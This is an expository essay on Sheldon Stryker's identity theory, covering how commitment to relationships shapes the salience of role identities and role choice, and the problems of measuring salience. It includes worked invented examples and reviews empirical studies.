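# Identity theory and the salience hierarchy of role identities

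## What does identity theory try to explain?

Identity theory is a sociological theory that tries to explain why people who could act in any of several roles choose one of them. The American sociologist Sheldon Stryker first stated it in 1968. He built it around the question of why one man with a free weekend afternoon takes his children to the zoo while another plays golf with his friends.

The example works only if each man could have chosen either option. Stryker meant the theory to explain choices of this kind. As the encyclopedia article *Identity Theory* points out, the theory explains far less about people such as prisoners, who have few real options in most of what they do.

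Identity theory tries to explain why one man spends a free afternoon with his children while another plays golf. Stryker wanted an explanation that goes further back than a difference in how much the two men like golf, to the people each man knows and what those relationships depend on. Suppose the first man knows most of his friends through his children's school, and his neighbors and his wife's relatives also deal with him largely as a father. He would lose a great deal if he stopped acting as one. Stryker's hypothesis is that being a father then ranks high among his identities, which makes him likely to spend a free afternoon as a father. The other man's friendships depend on the golf club, so by the same reasoning he is likely to spend the afternoon there.

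Stryker wanted to explain what he called role choice, which is acting on the expectations of one role when another was also possible. The theory addresses which role a person acts on. For example, it tries to explain why a man acts as a father by taking his children to the zoo, but not how patient he is with them there.

Social scientists also use the word "identity" in several ways. In *The Past, Present, and Future of an Identity Theory*, Stryker and Burke (2000) distinguish three. Some writers mean the culture of a people, which makes identity hard to tell from ethnicity. Others mean a person's identification with a group or category, as in social identity theory, a separate line of research begun by the psychologist Henri Tajfel. Stryker and Burke mean the parts of a self made up of the meanings people attach to the roles they play.

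### Positions, roles and role identities

A position is a recognized place in a set of relationships, such as parent, teacher or employee. A role is the behavior that other people expect of whoever holds the position. For example, people expect a woman to attend her child's school play because she is a parent, whatever else they know about her. A role identity is a role that a person has taken on as part of who they are. Stets and Burke, in *A Sociological Approach to Self and Identity*, quote Stryker's 1980 term for this, an "internalized positional designation". Other people label someone by their position, and the person comes to apply the label to themself.

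Stryker, drawing on the sociologist Gregory Stone, set two conditions for having an identity. Other people have to place the person in the position, and the person has to accept the placement. Under these conditions, an engineer whose colleagues all treat her as the office manager does not have that identity if she thinks of herself as an engineer who does people favors, because she has not accepted the placement. A man who thinks of himself as a novelist does not have that identity either if no editor, reader or fellow writer has ever treated him as one.

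The first condition makes identities social in a fairly strict sense, because a person can enact little of an identity without the people on the other side of it. Stets and Burke add that every identity has a counter-identity, held by somebody else, that gives it its purpose. A teacher acts as a teacher toward students, and a husband acts as a husband toward a wife.

The second condition matters because people carry what they have accepted from one situation to another. Serpe and Stryker (2011), in *The Symbolic Interactionist Perspective and Identity Theory*, treat identities as cognitive schemas, which are organized sets of associations that affect what people perceive and how they think about it. On this account, a man can bring the father identity into situations that have nothing to do with children. Without this condition, the theory could not explain what he does with the free afternoon,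 since the afternoon itself does not require him to act as either a father or a golfer.

One person can have many role identities, potentially one for each set of role relationships they take part in. The same woman may be a mother, a senator, a tennis player and a churchgoer. People also act on two identities at once, as when they talk to someone who is both a friend and a colleague.

### The formula Stryker inherited

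Stryker started from the work of the philosopher George Herbert Mead, whose lectures appeared in 1934 as *Mind, Self and Society*. Mead argued that people communicate through symbols that mean the same thing to both parties. To do anything together, each has to anticipate how the other will respond, and so has to see the situation from the other's side. Mead called this taking the role of the other. Someone who can do this can also see themself as other people do, and so has a self, which Mead defined as something that is an object to itself. People then plan and act partly on the basis of how they see themselves.

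The sociologist Herbert Blumer named this way of thinking symbolic interactionism in 1937. Its adherents hold that people do not merely react to a situation but act on their interpretation of it, using meanings they have worked out with others. They also hold that people's conceptions of themselves have an especially strong influence on what they do, and that those conceptions come, at least at first, mostly from how others respond to them. These last two premises together give the formula that sociologists attribute to Mead: society shapes self, and self shapes social behavior. What people do also changes both themselves and the society around them.

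A large part of the problem with this general picture is that it is difficult to imagine an observation that would contradict it. Serpe and Stryker argue that "society," "self" and "social behavior" are each too broad and vague for research. Everything around a person counts as society, everything they think about themselves counts as self, and whatever they do next counts as social behavior.

Blumer did not consider this a defect, because he thought people construct their behavior as they go along, so the meanings that guide them today may not apply tomorrow. He therefore believed that sociologists could understand an interaction after it happened but could not develop a general theory to predict one. He also distrusted numerical methods and preferred interviews, letters, diaries and other material in which people speak for themselves.

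His main opponent, Manford Kuhn, wanted precise generalizations and rigorous tests. Kuhn agreed that people create social structure by interacting, but held that this structure then constrains what they do. *Identity Theory*, a later handbook chapter by Stets and Serpe, describes the Twenty Statements Test, which Kuhn developed. The test asks people to give up to twenty answers to the question "Who am I?", and it gave symbolic interactionists a way to compare the selves of many people numerically. Stryker sided with Kuhn on method, but he still needed terms that researchers could measure. To get them, he first had to change Mead's picture of society.

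### A divided society and a divided self

Mead saw society as relatively undifferentiated and expected conflict to fade as smaller social units merged into larger ones. He saw the self similarly, as single and ideally coherent. Serpe and Stryker object that such a self makes it hard to explain how a person's roles can conflict. If a man has one undivided self, no part of him could favor spending a free afternoon at the zoo while another favored the golf course.

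Stryker's second complaint, about the tradition as a whole, was that its followers tended to treat society as a passing product of people's interpretations. Stets and Burke quote his remark that this dissolves structure "in a solvent of subjective definitions". He argued that some definitions of a situation are much more likely than others, even if people can perhaps define it in any way they like, and that a theory that ignores this cannot predict anything.

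Sheldon Stryker kept the premise that the self reflects society but changed the account of what society is. In his view, called structural symbolic interactionism, people form selves through interaction, and durable social structure decides whom they interact with and how. "Structure" here means patterns of interaction and relationship that persist, resist change and tend to reproduce themselves. Society on this view is made up of families, workplaces, congregations, clubs and neighborhoods, with divisions of class, age, gender, ethnicity and religion running across them. Some of these groups cooperate, some conflict, and some have little to do with each other. People spend their lives in a number of fairly small networks rather than in society as a whole, and they hold particular positions in each network.

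A self that reflects a society like this must have many parts, and they can conflict. The psychologist William James made a similar point in 1890, when he wrote that a person has, for practical purposes, as many social selves as there are groups whose opinion they care about. Stryker also proposed that these parts, or identities, form a salience hierarchy, ranked by how likely the person is to enact each one.

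Social structure affects the choice long before the free afternoon. Serpe and Stryker describe class, ethnicity, gender and similar divisions as boundaries that make two people more or less likely to form a relationship. A man who cannot afford golf fees and whose neighbors do not play will probably never have golfing friends, and therefore never acquire the golfer identity that competes with fatherhood on a Saturday.

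Stryker accepted that people make society and society makes people, but he gave society priority because everyone is born into existing relationships and cannot survive outside such relationships. A follower of Blumer could fairly reply that this is a choice of starting point that no evidence requires. That seems right, but it weakens his position only a little, because what matters for research is whether the hypotheses that follow from the choice hold up.

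### From Mead's three terms to Stryker's

Stryker derived those hypotheses by narrowing each of Mead's terms to one well-defined part. Serpe and Stryker explain the procedure by working backward from the outcome. "Social behavior" becomes role choice. "Self" becomes identity salience, the probability that a person will enact a given identity across situations. "Society" becomes commitment, the degree to which a person's relationships depend on having that identity.

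The last replacement is the least obvious, because in everyday speech commitment means conviction. Stryker took his sense of the word from a 1962 study by the sociologist William Kornhauser, who studied why some leaders of a radical movement stayed in their posts despite clear evidence that the movement could not reach its goals. The leaders who stayed had spouses in the movement, social lives that revolved around other members, and incomes from movement work. Leaders who had been drawn out of those relationships tended to leave. Stryker therefore measures commitment by the relationships a person would lose by giving up the identity, considering both their number and their emotional depth.

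| Mead's term | Stryker's replacement | In the case of the man at the zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Commitment | How many people he knows as a father, how close he is to them, and what he would lose if he stopped being one to them |
| Self | Identity salience | How likely he is to act as a father across all sorts of situations |
| Social behavior | Role choice | He takes the children to the zoo when he could have played golf |

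The central proposition is that commitment affects identity salience, which affects role choice. Unlike Mead's formula, it can turn out to be false, at either step. A researcher can ask a few hundred parents about the people they know through their children, estimate how salient the parent identity is for each of them, and record how they spend their free time. If the parents with the most ties do not have the more salient parent identity, that would count against the link between commitment and salience. If they do, but it makes no difference to how they spend their free time, that would count against the link between salience and role choice.

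Here too, Stryker allowed for influence in the opposite direction, from salience to commitment. A man who plays golf every week will make golfing friends, and his commitment to being a golfer will grow. But Stryker expected the effect of commitment on salience to be stronger, reasoning that an identity exists only in a person's thinking, which can change fairly easily, while commitment consists of dealings with other people, which are harder to rearrange.

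This narrower focus leaves gaps. Class, gender and ethnicity enter the basic proposition only through their effect on a person's relationships, although they also affect what a role means and what resources people bring to it. The encyclopedia article *Identity Theory* acknowledges that sociologists had barely begun to work out these wider effects. Not everyone has found the new terms clear, either. A critique also titled *Identity Theory* (2020) starts from the complaint that after half a century nobody had closely analyzed the theory's terms and arguments. Although precision was the theory's main advantage over Mead, its leading researchers still had to clarify it. *Getting Identity Theory (IT) Right*, by Stets, Burke and colleagues (2020) in the same book series, restated the definitions, propositions and scope conditions and answered what they regarded as misunderstandings.

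### The main statements, and a second strand

Stryker published the first, minimal version of the theory in a 1968 article, "Identity Salience and Role Performance", in the *Journal of Marriage and the Family*. The example of the zoo and the golf course comes from this article. It also proposed that the self has an emotional side as well as a cognitive one, an idea that researchers then did not pursue for years. His 1980 book, *Symbolic Interactionism: A Social Structural Version*, states the theory more fully and sets out the view of society on which it rests.

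Stryker's strand of identity theory tries to explain how social relationships organize a person's identities and so affect which one the person acts on. The sociologist Peter Burke's strand tries to explain what people do once an identity is active. It holds that they compare how others seem to see them with how they see themselves, and try to make the two match if they differ.

The later sections apply Stryker's question to language models, which are computer systems trained on text. These models can write as many different characters, but by default they write as a helpful assistant.

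## How do relationships make one identity more salient than another?

In Stryker's theory, relationships make an identity more salient through commitment, which consists of the relationships a person would lose by giving up that identity. A relationship adds to commitment only if the person values it and it depends on the identity. For example, a woman who sings in a choir may have a friend there who is also her neighbor. They would still see each other if she left, so the friendship adds little to her commitment to being a singer, however much she values it. Her relationship with a tenor whose company she enjoys but whom she sees only at rehearsals adds more, because she would probably never see him again if she left.

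This definition leaves out much of what people would ordinarily call a loss. The radical leaders Kornhauser studied stood to lose their incomes as well as their friends, but lost wages do not count toward commitment as Stryker defines it. It also does not matter whether the person likes the identity. A man who dislikes running the family shop can be strongly committed to being a shopkeeper if his relationships with his parents, his brothers and many of his neighbors depend on it.

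### Number of ties and depth of attachment

Commitment to an identity, or what a person would lose by giving it up, takes two forms. Interactional commitment is the number of relationships the person has through the identity and the number of links among them. Affective commitment is the depth of the person's emotional attachment to the people in those relationships. A mail carrier may know two hundred people through her job and feel attached to none of them. A man who looks after his elderly father may have only that one relationship as a carer and dread losing it. In their earliest surveys, Stryker and Serpe measured commitment as a single quantity, but Serpe later found that the answers fell into two related clusters, each with its own effect on salience.

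Stryker's basic hypothesis is that commitment of either kind makes an identity more salient. An identity should become more salient as the person has more relationships through it and as they become more attached to the people in those relationships.

It makes sense that ties in several networks should also raise an identity's salience. The encyclopedia article *Identity Theory* gives the example of a man who relates as a husband to his wife, her friends, her relatives and the members of a couples' bridge club. If he stopped being a husband, he would put all of these relationships at risk. He also has reason to act as a husband in several settings, whereas a bowler whose acquaintances all belong to one team has reason to act as a bowler mainly at the alley.

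Networks can also overlap, with the same people belonging to more than one. In *Making Good on a Promise*, Stryker, Serpe and Matthew Hunt (2005) studied the sources of commitment to family, work and voluntary associations among white, black and Latino adults in southern California. Overlap had a strong effect on commitment, and Serpe and Stryker suggest that this may be because it creates trust. But overlap may also make a relationship less dependent on any one identity, even as it makes the relationship stronger. If a woman's colleague also belongs to her church, she could leave her job and still see him on Sundays, so on the cost definition their friendship depends less on her job. A survey that measured only contact and closeness would detect the added strength but not the reduced dependence.

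According to the encyclopedia article, researchers were still exploring how relationships make an identity more salient. One possibility is that people who know a man as a father keep asking him about his children, so he gets into the habit of thinking and talking as a father. A 1991 study by Serpe is consistent with this. Among 320 college freshmen, an identity was more salient if the student was more attached to the people they knew through it, and also if they spent more time thinking about and planning for the role.

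### Why commitment should change more slowly

Stryker expects commitment to change more slowly than salience because commitment involves other people. A man can quickly decide that he is no longer much of a golfer and begin to mention golf less, but his commitment stays much the same until his golfing friends stop calling and his regular partner finds someone else. Until then they keep treating him as a golfer, which will tend to raise the identity's salience again.

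This claim can only describe the usual case. When a factory closes, an engineer can lose contact with forty colleagues in a day, though she may go on introducing herself as an engineer for a year. Her commitment changes faster than the salience of her identity, which is the reverse of what Stryker expects, although commitment still influences salience. A later section covers the test of which influences the other more over time.

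### An illustration with two identities

This example and its numbers are invented. Ana is a teacher and a climber. For two versions of her life, the table shows how many people she would lose touch with if she gave up each identity, and how close she feels to those people on average.

| Version of Ana's life | Identity | People she would lose | Average closeness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Teacher | 20 | 7 |
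| First | Climber | 6 | 4 |
| Second | Teacher | 20 | 3 |
| Second | Climber | 6 | 9 |

In the first version, both kinds of commitment favor the teacher identity. Ana knows more people as a teacher and is closer to them, so Stryker would expect her to be more likely to act as a teacher across situations. In the second version, interactional commitment favors the teacher identity by 20 people to 6, but affective commitment favors the climber identity by 9 points to 3.

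The basic hypothesis does not predict which identity is more salient in the second version, because it does not specify how much closeness is equivalent to an extra tie. Suppose each additional tie raises an identity's salience by an amount *a*, and each additional point of average closeness raises it by *c*. The teacher identity has 14 more ties and 6 fewer points of closeness, so it is more salient if 14*a* is greater than 6*c*, which means a tie must add more salience than about 0.43 points of closeness. A researcher who instead added up Ana's closeness to each person would get 60 for teacher and 54 for climber. If three of her colleagues retired, the teacher total would fall to 51 (17 people at 3 points each), and climber would rank higher.

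Counting ties carelessly could also change the result. Suppose that eight of the twenty teachers would stay friends with Ana after she left the profession, and that her average closeness to the other twelve is still 3. The difference in ties then falls from 14 to 6, so a tie has to be worth more than one point of closeness for the teacher identity to rank higher.

Researchers normally estimate weights like *a* and *c* from the same people whose identity salience they are trying to explain, so a conflict like Ana's would test Stryker's theory only if they had first estimated the weights from other people. In the first version of her life, a more salient climber identity would be evidence against the theory even without the weights.

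### What happened when students joined science programs

In 2012, Merolla, Serpe, Stryker and Schultz published a test that also covers a step before commitment, the settings in which people acquire relationships. They used a panel that, according to Serpe and Stryker, followed 1,365 science students at American universities. The analysis covered 892 of these students over four surveys between fall 2007 and spring 2009; 71 percent were women, 43 percent black and 38 percent Latino. Many belonged to programs that the National Institutes of Health funds to train minority students for research. The programs differ in content, but all bring science students together and require them to keep a science major. They suit a test of the theory because students who give up science also lose their place in the group.

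To measure affective commitment, the researchers asked how much a student would miss other science students after losing contact with them, how close the student was to them, and how important they were to the student. To measure interactional commitment, they asked how often the student socialized with other science students, how many hours a week they spent together, and how much money the student spent on this socializing. Only the question about missing people directly concerns a loss. The others measure contact and closeness, and would fit the cost definition only if the contact ended along with the identity. A student who shares an apartment with two biologists spends many hours with science students, but would probably keep living with them after switching to history.

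The two kinds of commitment correlated at 0.70 in this sample, so the researchers combined them into one measure. Other studies, often using different questions, have typically found a correlation of about 0.40. At 0.40, differences in one kind account for only about 16 percent of the variation in the other, so conflicts like Ana's should be fairly common.

The survey results matched what Stryker would expect. Students who entered a program between the first and second surveys reported more commitment at the second than students who were never in one (standardized coefficient 0.46, with variables measured in standard deviations). Students who stayed in a program throughout also reported more (0.22). Those who left did not differ reliably from those who had never belonged.

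Commitment at the second survey then predicted salience at the third. The researchers measured salience by asking students how likely they were to mention wanting to be a scientist to various people, such as a coworker or a friend of a family member. The effect was fairly small, with a coefficient of 0.14 when earlier salience was held constant. Being in a program also predicted salience directly, rather than through commitment, with coefficients of about 0.35 both for students who stayed and for those who entered. The survey questions may have missed some of the students' commitment. The programs may also make students think of themselves as scientists in ways that have little to do with friendship, such as by giving them research to do.

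Salience at the first survey predicted commitment at the second with a coefficient of 0.23, larger than the 0.14 for the effect of commitment on salience. This seems to count against Stryker's claim that commitment shapes salience, but the two coefficients can't be compared fairly. The researchers controlled for earlier salience when they estimated the effect of commitment, but they couldn't control for earlier commitment when they estimated the effect of salience, because they had no measure of it from the first survey. Some of the 0.23 may therefore reflect commitment that the students already had.

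The missing measure also weakens the case that programs create commitment. Nobody assigned students to programs at random, and students who already had many friends in science may have been more likely to join. The researchers also acknowledge that measuring only one identity was a limitation. They could show that the science student identity became more or less salient, but not that it came to rank above other identities, such as daughter or athlete.

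### Other tests of the hypothesis

Stryker and Serpe's 1982 study of religious identity, discussed in a later section, was the first test of the link between commitment and salience. Hoelter (1983) then tested commitment alongside another possible source of salience, how well people think they perform a role, and found support for both among university students. If he was right, relationships only partly explain salience. A violinist with few friends in her orchestra might still have a highly salient identity as a musician because she thinks she plays well.

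Serpe and Stryker also describe Lee's research on high-school students in a summer science program. For both girls and boys, greater affective commitment to the science identity went with greater salience. The effects were contemporaneous, however, so they cannot show whether the commitment came first.

In the southern California study, Stryker and Serpe found that education, income, age, gender and ethnicity helped determine who entered relationships, but had only weak direct effects on how committed people were once in them.

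Reviewers also cite Nuttbrock and Freudiger's 1991 study of first-time mothers as support for Stryker. In Serpe and Stryker's summary, women for whom being a mother was more salient were more likely to engage in mothering behavior and make sacrifices in other parts of daily life, and they sought less help from husbands, family and friends. These results concern the effects of salience, so they do not help show that relationships produce it. They are also weaker evidence about behavior than the summary suggests. According to Gaunt and Scott, in *Parents’ Involvement in Childcare*, Nuttbrock and Freudiger studied mothers' intentions and attitudes to the role but did not measure their actual behavior.

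### Commitment as a feeling about the identity

Jackson (1981), in *Measurement of Commitment to Role Identities*, treated commitment as the strength of a person's emotional response to an identity rather than as a matter of relationships. She attributed the idea to Stryker, although her measure does not count the people whom a person would lose by giving up the identity.

Jackson asked 309 college students to name seven identities, one each from areas such as family, work and religion, and to rank them by importance. The students then marked 23 statements true or false for the identities they ranked highest and lowest. Each statement had a blank for the name of the identity. About half the statements concerned the identity's effect on things like reading, conversation and decisions, and the rest concerned its importance to the person. Scores could range from 0 to 23, and the students averaged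 17.8 for their highest-ranked identity and 6.1 for their lowest. Seventy of them also completed the statements for the identity in the middle of their ranking and averaged about 14.

The index is also reliable. When Jackson retested some of a second group of 288 students about two weeks later, their scores for four identities correlated between 0.84 and 0.95 with their earlier ones. But the index and the ranking may not measure the same thing. The second group rated being a family member as more important than being a peer (86 versus 81 out of 100), yet scored higher on the index for being a peer (18.4 versus 15.7). Perhaps friends came up more often than family in their reading, conversation and decisions.

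A larger problem, at least for testing Stryker's hypothesis, is that Jackson's index overlaps with measures of salience. The first statement in the index is about making an effort to listen to or join conversations about the identity. Researchers measure salience with very similar questions about whether a person would bring the identity up. If a study found that people with high scores on the index also had more salient identities, some of the correlation would come from the similarity between the questions.

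### Commitment to a meaning

In *An Identity Theory Approach to Commitment*, Burke and Reitzes (1991) depart further from Stryker by arguing that commitment connects a person to a stable set of meanings they attach to themself, rather than to role partners. For example, one student may take being a student to mean being studious, while another takes it to mean being sociable. On this definition, each can be committed to being their own kind of student, and their behavior is consistent because that meaning is stable. Role partners would presumably still matter, because people need others to see them as they see themselves, but one partner could replace another.

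Commitment also has different effects under the two definitions. Stryker expects it to make an identity more salient. Burke and Reitzes found, in data on college students, that it strengthened the connection between a student's identity and how the student performed the role. If two students both thought of themselves as studious, the more committed one would be more likely to study. Burke and Reitzes also found that commitment had several independent bases, some cognitive and some emotional, so counting friends would measure at most part of it.

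The way to decide between these definitions is to find cases in which a person keeps the relationships tied to an identity but not the work that gives it meaning, or the reverse. Suppose a nurse thinks of nursing as caring for patients, and her hospital moves her to a desk job. If she keeps the same colleagues and they still deal with her as a nurse, she would lose as much as before by giving up the identity, so Stryker would expect its salience to stay about the same. Burke and Reitzes would have reason to expect her to resist the change or look for another post, because the job no longer fits what being a nurse means to her. If she instead kept caring for patients but moved to a new city where she knew nobody, Stryker would expect the identity to become less salient unless she formed new relationships through it, while her commitment to its meaning could remain unchanged.

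Testing Jackson's definition would require a different comparison, between people who feel strongly about an identity but have few relationships through it and people who have many relationships but little feeling. A man who still thinks of himself as a devout Catholic, but no longer knows anyone at his church, would belong to the first group. If his religious identity were as salient as that of a regular churchgoer with equally strong feelings, relationships would seem to matter less than Stryker thought. Researchers would first have to remove the statements in Jackson's index that overlap with salience.

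Surveys of a large group could also test Stryker's definition of commitment against Burke and Reitzes's without waiting for anyone to change jobs. The surveys would need to measure people's relationships, what the identity means to them, its salience and their behavior. If relationships predicted later salience among people who gave the identity the same meaning, that would favor Stryker. If people more attached to the identity acted more in line with its meaning, even among those with equal numbers of ties, that would favor Burke and Reitzes. Both results could turn out to be true, which would mean that the two definitions of commitment describe different things.

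The science-student surveys come close to what such a test requires. Commitment predicted students' intention to pursue a scientific career even when the researchers held salience constant (coefficient 0.11), so commitment does not seem to work only through salience. But the surveys did not measure what being a scientist meant to the students, so they cannot show whether attachment to that meaning explains the rest of commitment's influence.

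## What does it mean for one identity to rank above another?

In Stryker's salience hierarchy, a woman's identity as a nurse ranks above her identity as a gardener if she more often acts as a nurse in situations where she could act as either.

The encyclopedia article *Identity Theory* also defines salience in another way, as the difference between people in how likely they are to enact a given identity in a given situation. Suppose a neighbor at a party mentions a sore knee. If one nurse would probably offer advice and her colleague would probably change the subject, the nurse identity is more salient for the first nurse than for her colleague. This comparison does not establish how each woman's own identities rank against each other.

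### How the two definitions can disagree

In this invented example, Dana and Luis are both parents and runners. The table shows how often each acted as a parent on ten occasions of three kinds. On the other occasions, they acted as runners.

| Situation | Dana acts as a parent | Luis acts as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Free Saturday | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lunch with colleagues | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
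| Party with strangers | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| All three | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Across all thirty occasions, Dana acts as a parent 40 percent of the time and Luis 60 percent. Being a runner therefore ranks first for Dana, and being a parent ranks first for Luis. But on a free Saturday Dana is much more likely than Luis to act as a parent, the opposite of what someone who knew only their hierarchies would expect.

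Dana's ranking also depends on how often each situation comes up. If free Saturdays made up 60 percent of her occasions, and lunches and parties 20 percent each, she would act as a parent 60 percent of the time. Her two identities would then swap ranks even though she behaved the same way in each situation. A probability "across situations" therefore means little until a researcher specifies the situations.

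A ranking also doesn't show how close two identities are in salience. An identity that a person enacts on 51 percent of occasions ranks above one they enact on 49 percent, but knowing this order would barely help predict which one they will enact next.

### Other things that "salient" and "higher" can mean

*Relationships Among Multiple Identities* (Burke, 2001) distinguishes salience from activation. An identity is active while a person is trying to get others to see them as they see themselves, and its salience is the probability that it will become active. A sleeping nurse's identity as a nurse may be highly salient, but it is not active.

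Burke also describes a separate hierarchy of control, in which more abstract identities set the standards for more specific ones. A professor who sees herself as a person with high standards may therefore expect more of herself as a teacher. Her general identity ranks above her teaching identity in this hierarchy, whether or not she is more likely to enact it.

Psychologists often use "salience" to mean something's power to attract attention. Anderson and Matheny (2004), in *Paying Attention To The Construct Of Salience In Identity-related Literature and Beyond*, give the example of the black swan in *Swan Lake*, who stands out because every other dancer wears white. They found identity theory's use of the term unclear. Stryker's definitions do differ from this one, though, because a person carries a salient identity from one situation to the next, whereas the dancer would stop standing out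 if the others wore black too.

### Why a salient identity should affect what people notice

If salience is only a probability, it does not explain much. Saying that Dana acts as a runner because her runner identity is salient would only mean that she does it because she is likely to do it. In the schema account, for which Stryker drew on the psychologist Hazel Markus, the associations that make up an identity affect what a person notices, and this effect is meant to add a cause.

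Dana's runner schema might connect shoes, weather, injuries, races and the people she runs with. When something in a situation matches one part of the schema, she more easily thinks of the rest. Suppose a colleague says at lunch that he is going to Lisbon. Dana notices a chance to use her runner identity, so she wonders whether the city has a half marathon and asks if he runs. Luis, who has more associations with being a parent, notices a chance to use that identity and asks whether Lisbon is a good place to take children.

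Research on social identity offers some support for the idea that identities affect perception. *ASIA* (Koschate, Naserian and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Swiss participants reported a stronger smell of chocolate than non-Swiss participants did after researchers brought Swiss identity to mind. But because the researchers prompted the identity, the result does not show that people with a more salient identity notice more without a prompt.

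### What people with a salient identity should do

Identity theory predicts that people will enact a salient identity more often than a less salient one, see more situations as occasions for it, and look for such occasions.

Stets and Serpe's handbook chapter *Identity Theory* gives the example of a man who, while speaking to a professional organization on a subject unrelated to family, works in the news that he has become a grandfather. Most speakers would not have seen the talk as an occasion to mention it. Someone might also look for occasions to act on an identity, like a runner who moves to a new city and finds a running club before she has unpacked.

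Researchers can easily confuse these effects when measuring them. Suppose Dana and a friend each run on half the occasions when they could, but Dana arranges ten chances to run in a month while her friend has four. Dana will run five times and her friend twice. A researcher who only counted runs would conclude that Dana is more likely to run when she has the chance, when in fact she just creates more chances. To tell the two effects apart, the researcher would have to record the occasions as well as the runs.

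Deciding which occasions to count is also difficult. If Dana sees an opening to talk about running where her friend sees none, the situation is open for Dana but not for her friend. Counting only the occasions that each woman recognized would leave out part of the effect of salience.

### Asking people what they would tell a stranger

Researchers usually measure salience with questions like those in the science-student surveys. Stets and Serpe's chapter describes a version in which people imagine meeting someone for the first time and rate how certain they are that they would mention the identity, from "almost certainly would not" to "almost certainly would". A new acquaintance does not yet expect the respondent to act on that identity, so mentioning it probably reflects the respondent's own readiness to use it.

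A researcher could instead ask people what they would tell a stranger about themselves first, second, and so on. This produces a ranking, which matches the idea of a hierarchy more directly. It also prevents people from claiming that they would almost certainly mention everything.

Rankings, however, leave out some of the information in ratings. Suppose one woman rates her chance of mentioning that she is a parent at 9 out of 10 and that she is a nurse at 8, while another gives ratings of 4 and 3. Both rank parent first. If they use the scale in the same way, their ratings also show that the first woman is more likely to mention being a nurse than the second is to mention being a parent. Rankings are therefore suitable for comparing one person's identities, but ratings are better for comparing people.

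Researchers can also rank identities by asking people to choose between them in pairs, as they have done for prominence (how much people say an identity matters to them). This takes a while, since seven identities make 21 pairs, but it can reveal that a person has no consistent ranking. Someone might choose parent over nurse, nurse over runner, and runner over parent, perhaps because each pair made them think of a different situation.

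### Making people choose

In *Identity Salience and Identity Importance in Identity Theory*, Morris (2013) tried to measure something closer to role choice. People at a large state university and a nearby junior college wrote down the role most important to how they thought of themselves, then another of similar importance. Morris asked which role they would keep their commitment to if they could act on only one of the two. Of the 1,330 people whose answers Morris analyzed, 761 (57 percent) chose the role they had written first.

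Unlike a rating of one identity, this gives an order for each person, but not a probability, because each person chose only once. The figure would be 57 percent whether everyone favored their first role on 57 percent of occasions or 57 percent of people always favored it and the rest never did. Only repeated choices by the same people could distinguish these possibilities.

Morris's example may also have affected the answers. Participants read about a family dinner that would keep them from studying for a test the next day. Morris told them to answer in general, but family and academic roles were also the ones they most often wrote down, so some participants may have just decided whether to skip the dinner.

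### Do these answers predict what people do?

When people report what they would say or choose, researchers do not observe an actual choice. Stets and Serpe similarly argue that people in studies that use imagined situations may lack the experience to answer well and may behave differently when the situation actually occurs.

Morris's results give some reason to doubt that the imagined choice measures the probability of enacting a role. Participants reported how often they were actively involved in each role, on a scale from once a year to daily. Morris used the answers to measure interactional commitment, but they are also reports of how often people enact the role. Their correlation with choosing the first role was -0.008, practically zero. If the imagined choice measured that probability, it should probably have had some relationship with how often people enacted the role.

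This does not show that the measure fails. A student who goes to class every day may have little choice about it, and Stryker's theory concerns choices. Participants may also have been heavily involved in most of the roles they considered important, which would leave little variation to detect. And as Stryker would expect, people who considered their associates in the first role more important were more likely to pick that role in the imagined choice, although the correlation was only 0.175.

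Defenders of the usual survey questions can reply that telling someone about an identity is a way of enacting it. The grandfather at the professional meeting, for example, enacts his identity only by talking. This seems right, but talk is only one kind of enactment, and things other than salience affect it. Strangers often ask each other about work, so people may mention a job that they would happily neglect for almost anything else.

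People also have reasons to hide some identities. *Chronic and contextual identity salience* (2024) argues that questions about disclosure can therefore underestimate salience. A gay man who conceals his sexuality at work may think about it more because he has to be careful. The researchers instead developed a questionnaire that separately measures constant thinking about an identity and thinking that occurs only when something prompts it. Among 1,069 people from sexual and gender minorities, those who thought about the identity more when prompted also concealed it more. Constant thinking was unrelated to concealment once the researchers controlled for prompted thinking.

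Stryker could accept all of this and still say that the man's gay identity has low salience at work, because he is unlikely to enact it there. The case is harder to fit with the schema account, because the man may be very quick to notice anything related to his sexuality, such as a question about his weekend, and use what he notices to avoid the subject. Readiness to notice that an identity is relevant can therefore differ from readiness to act on it, so researchers need to measure the two separately.

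### When the question affects the answer

Koschate and colleagues raise two further problems with self-reports. The first is that asking whether someone is thinking of themselves as a student may cause them to do so. *Social identity switching* asked people whether they were thinking of themselves as a feminist or parent "right now", but only about the identity it had already prompted, to avoid bringing the other to mind. The second is that people may be unable to tell which identity is affecting them. An open question that does not name an identity avoids the first problem but not the second.

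These questions concern a momentary state, but a survey of lasting salience could have the same problem. Morris reduced it by letting people name their own roles, though the examples Morris gave included "student". A third of the participants listed an academic role first. Many of them were full-time students, so their answers may be accurate, but Morris acknowledged that the examples could have influenced them.

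Some evidence suggests that measures of this general kind reflect more than a passing mood. *How Often Do You Think About Your Relationship With Nature?* measured the salience of environmental identity by how often people thought about it and found that it was fairly stable over several weeks. But people may still consistently misjudge what they would do.

### The problem of circularity

Measuring salience from past behavior avoids self-reports, but it makes the prediction that people enact salient identities more often circular. Suppose a researcher sees that Dana ran often last year, concludes that her runner identity is salient, and predicts that she will run often this year. The prediction will probably be correct, but it would also be correct if Dana ran out of habit or on her doctor's orders, so it provides no evidence that an identity is responsible.

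The usual survey questions avoid the most obvious form of this problem because researchers can compare what people say they would tell a stranger about themselves with a separate measure, such as the hours they spend on a role. A better test would also hold past behavior constant. If two people ran equally often last year, and the one with the more salient runner identity runs more this year, salience predicts a difference that past running does not.

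Past behavior can also provide a fair test if it comes from a different kind of situation. For instance, a researcher could record how often people bring up running at lunch and see whether this predicts who joins a running club after moving to a new city. That prediction could easily fail, since some people may enjoy talking about running more than doing it.

With a behavioral measure, researchers could still test whether relationships make an identity more salient, but "salience" would then just mean how often people enact the identity. The theory would connect relationships to behavior without showing that relationships affect behavior through anything about the self.

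A similar problem can arise with measures of interactional commitment that count hours, as the science-student surveys did. Someone who spends ten hours a week singing with a choir is enacting her singer identity during those hours. If a researcher uses commitment to predict how much time she spends singing, the same ten hours may be counted in both the predictor and the outcome. Counting the people she would lose touch with if she left the choir would avoid this.

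### Recording choices in daily life

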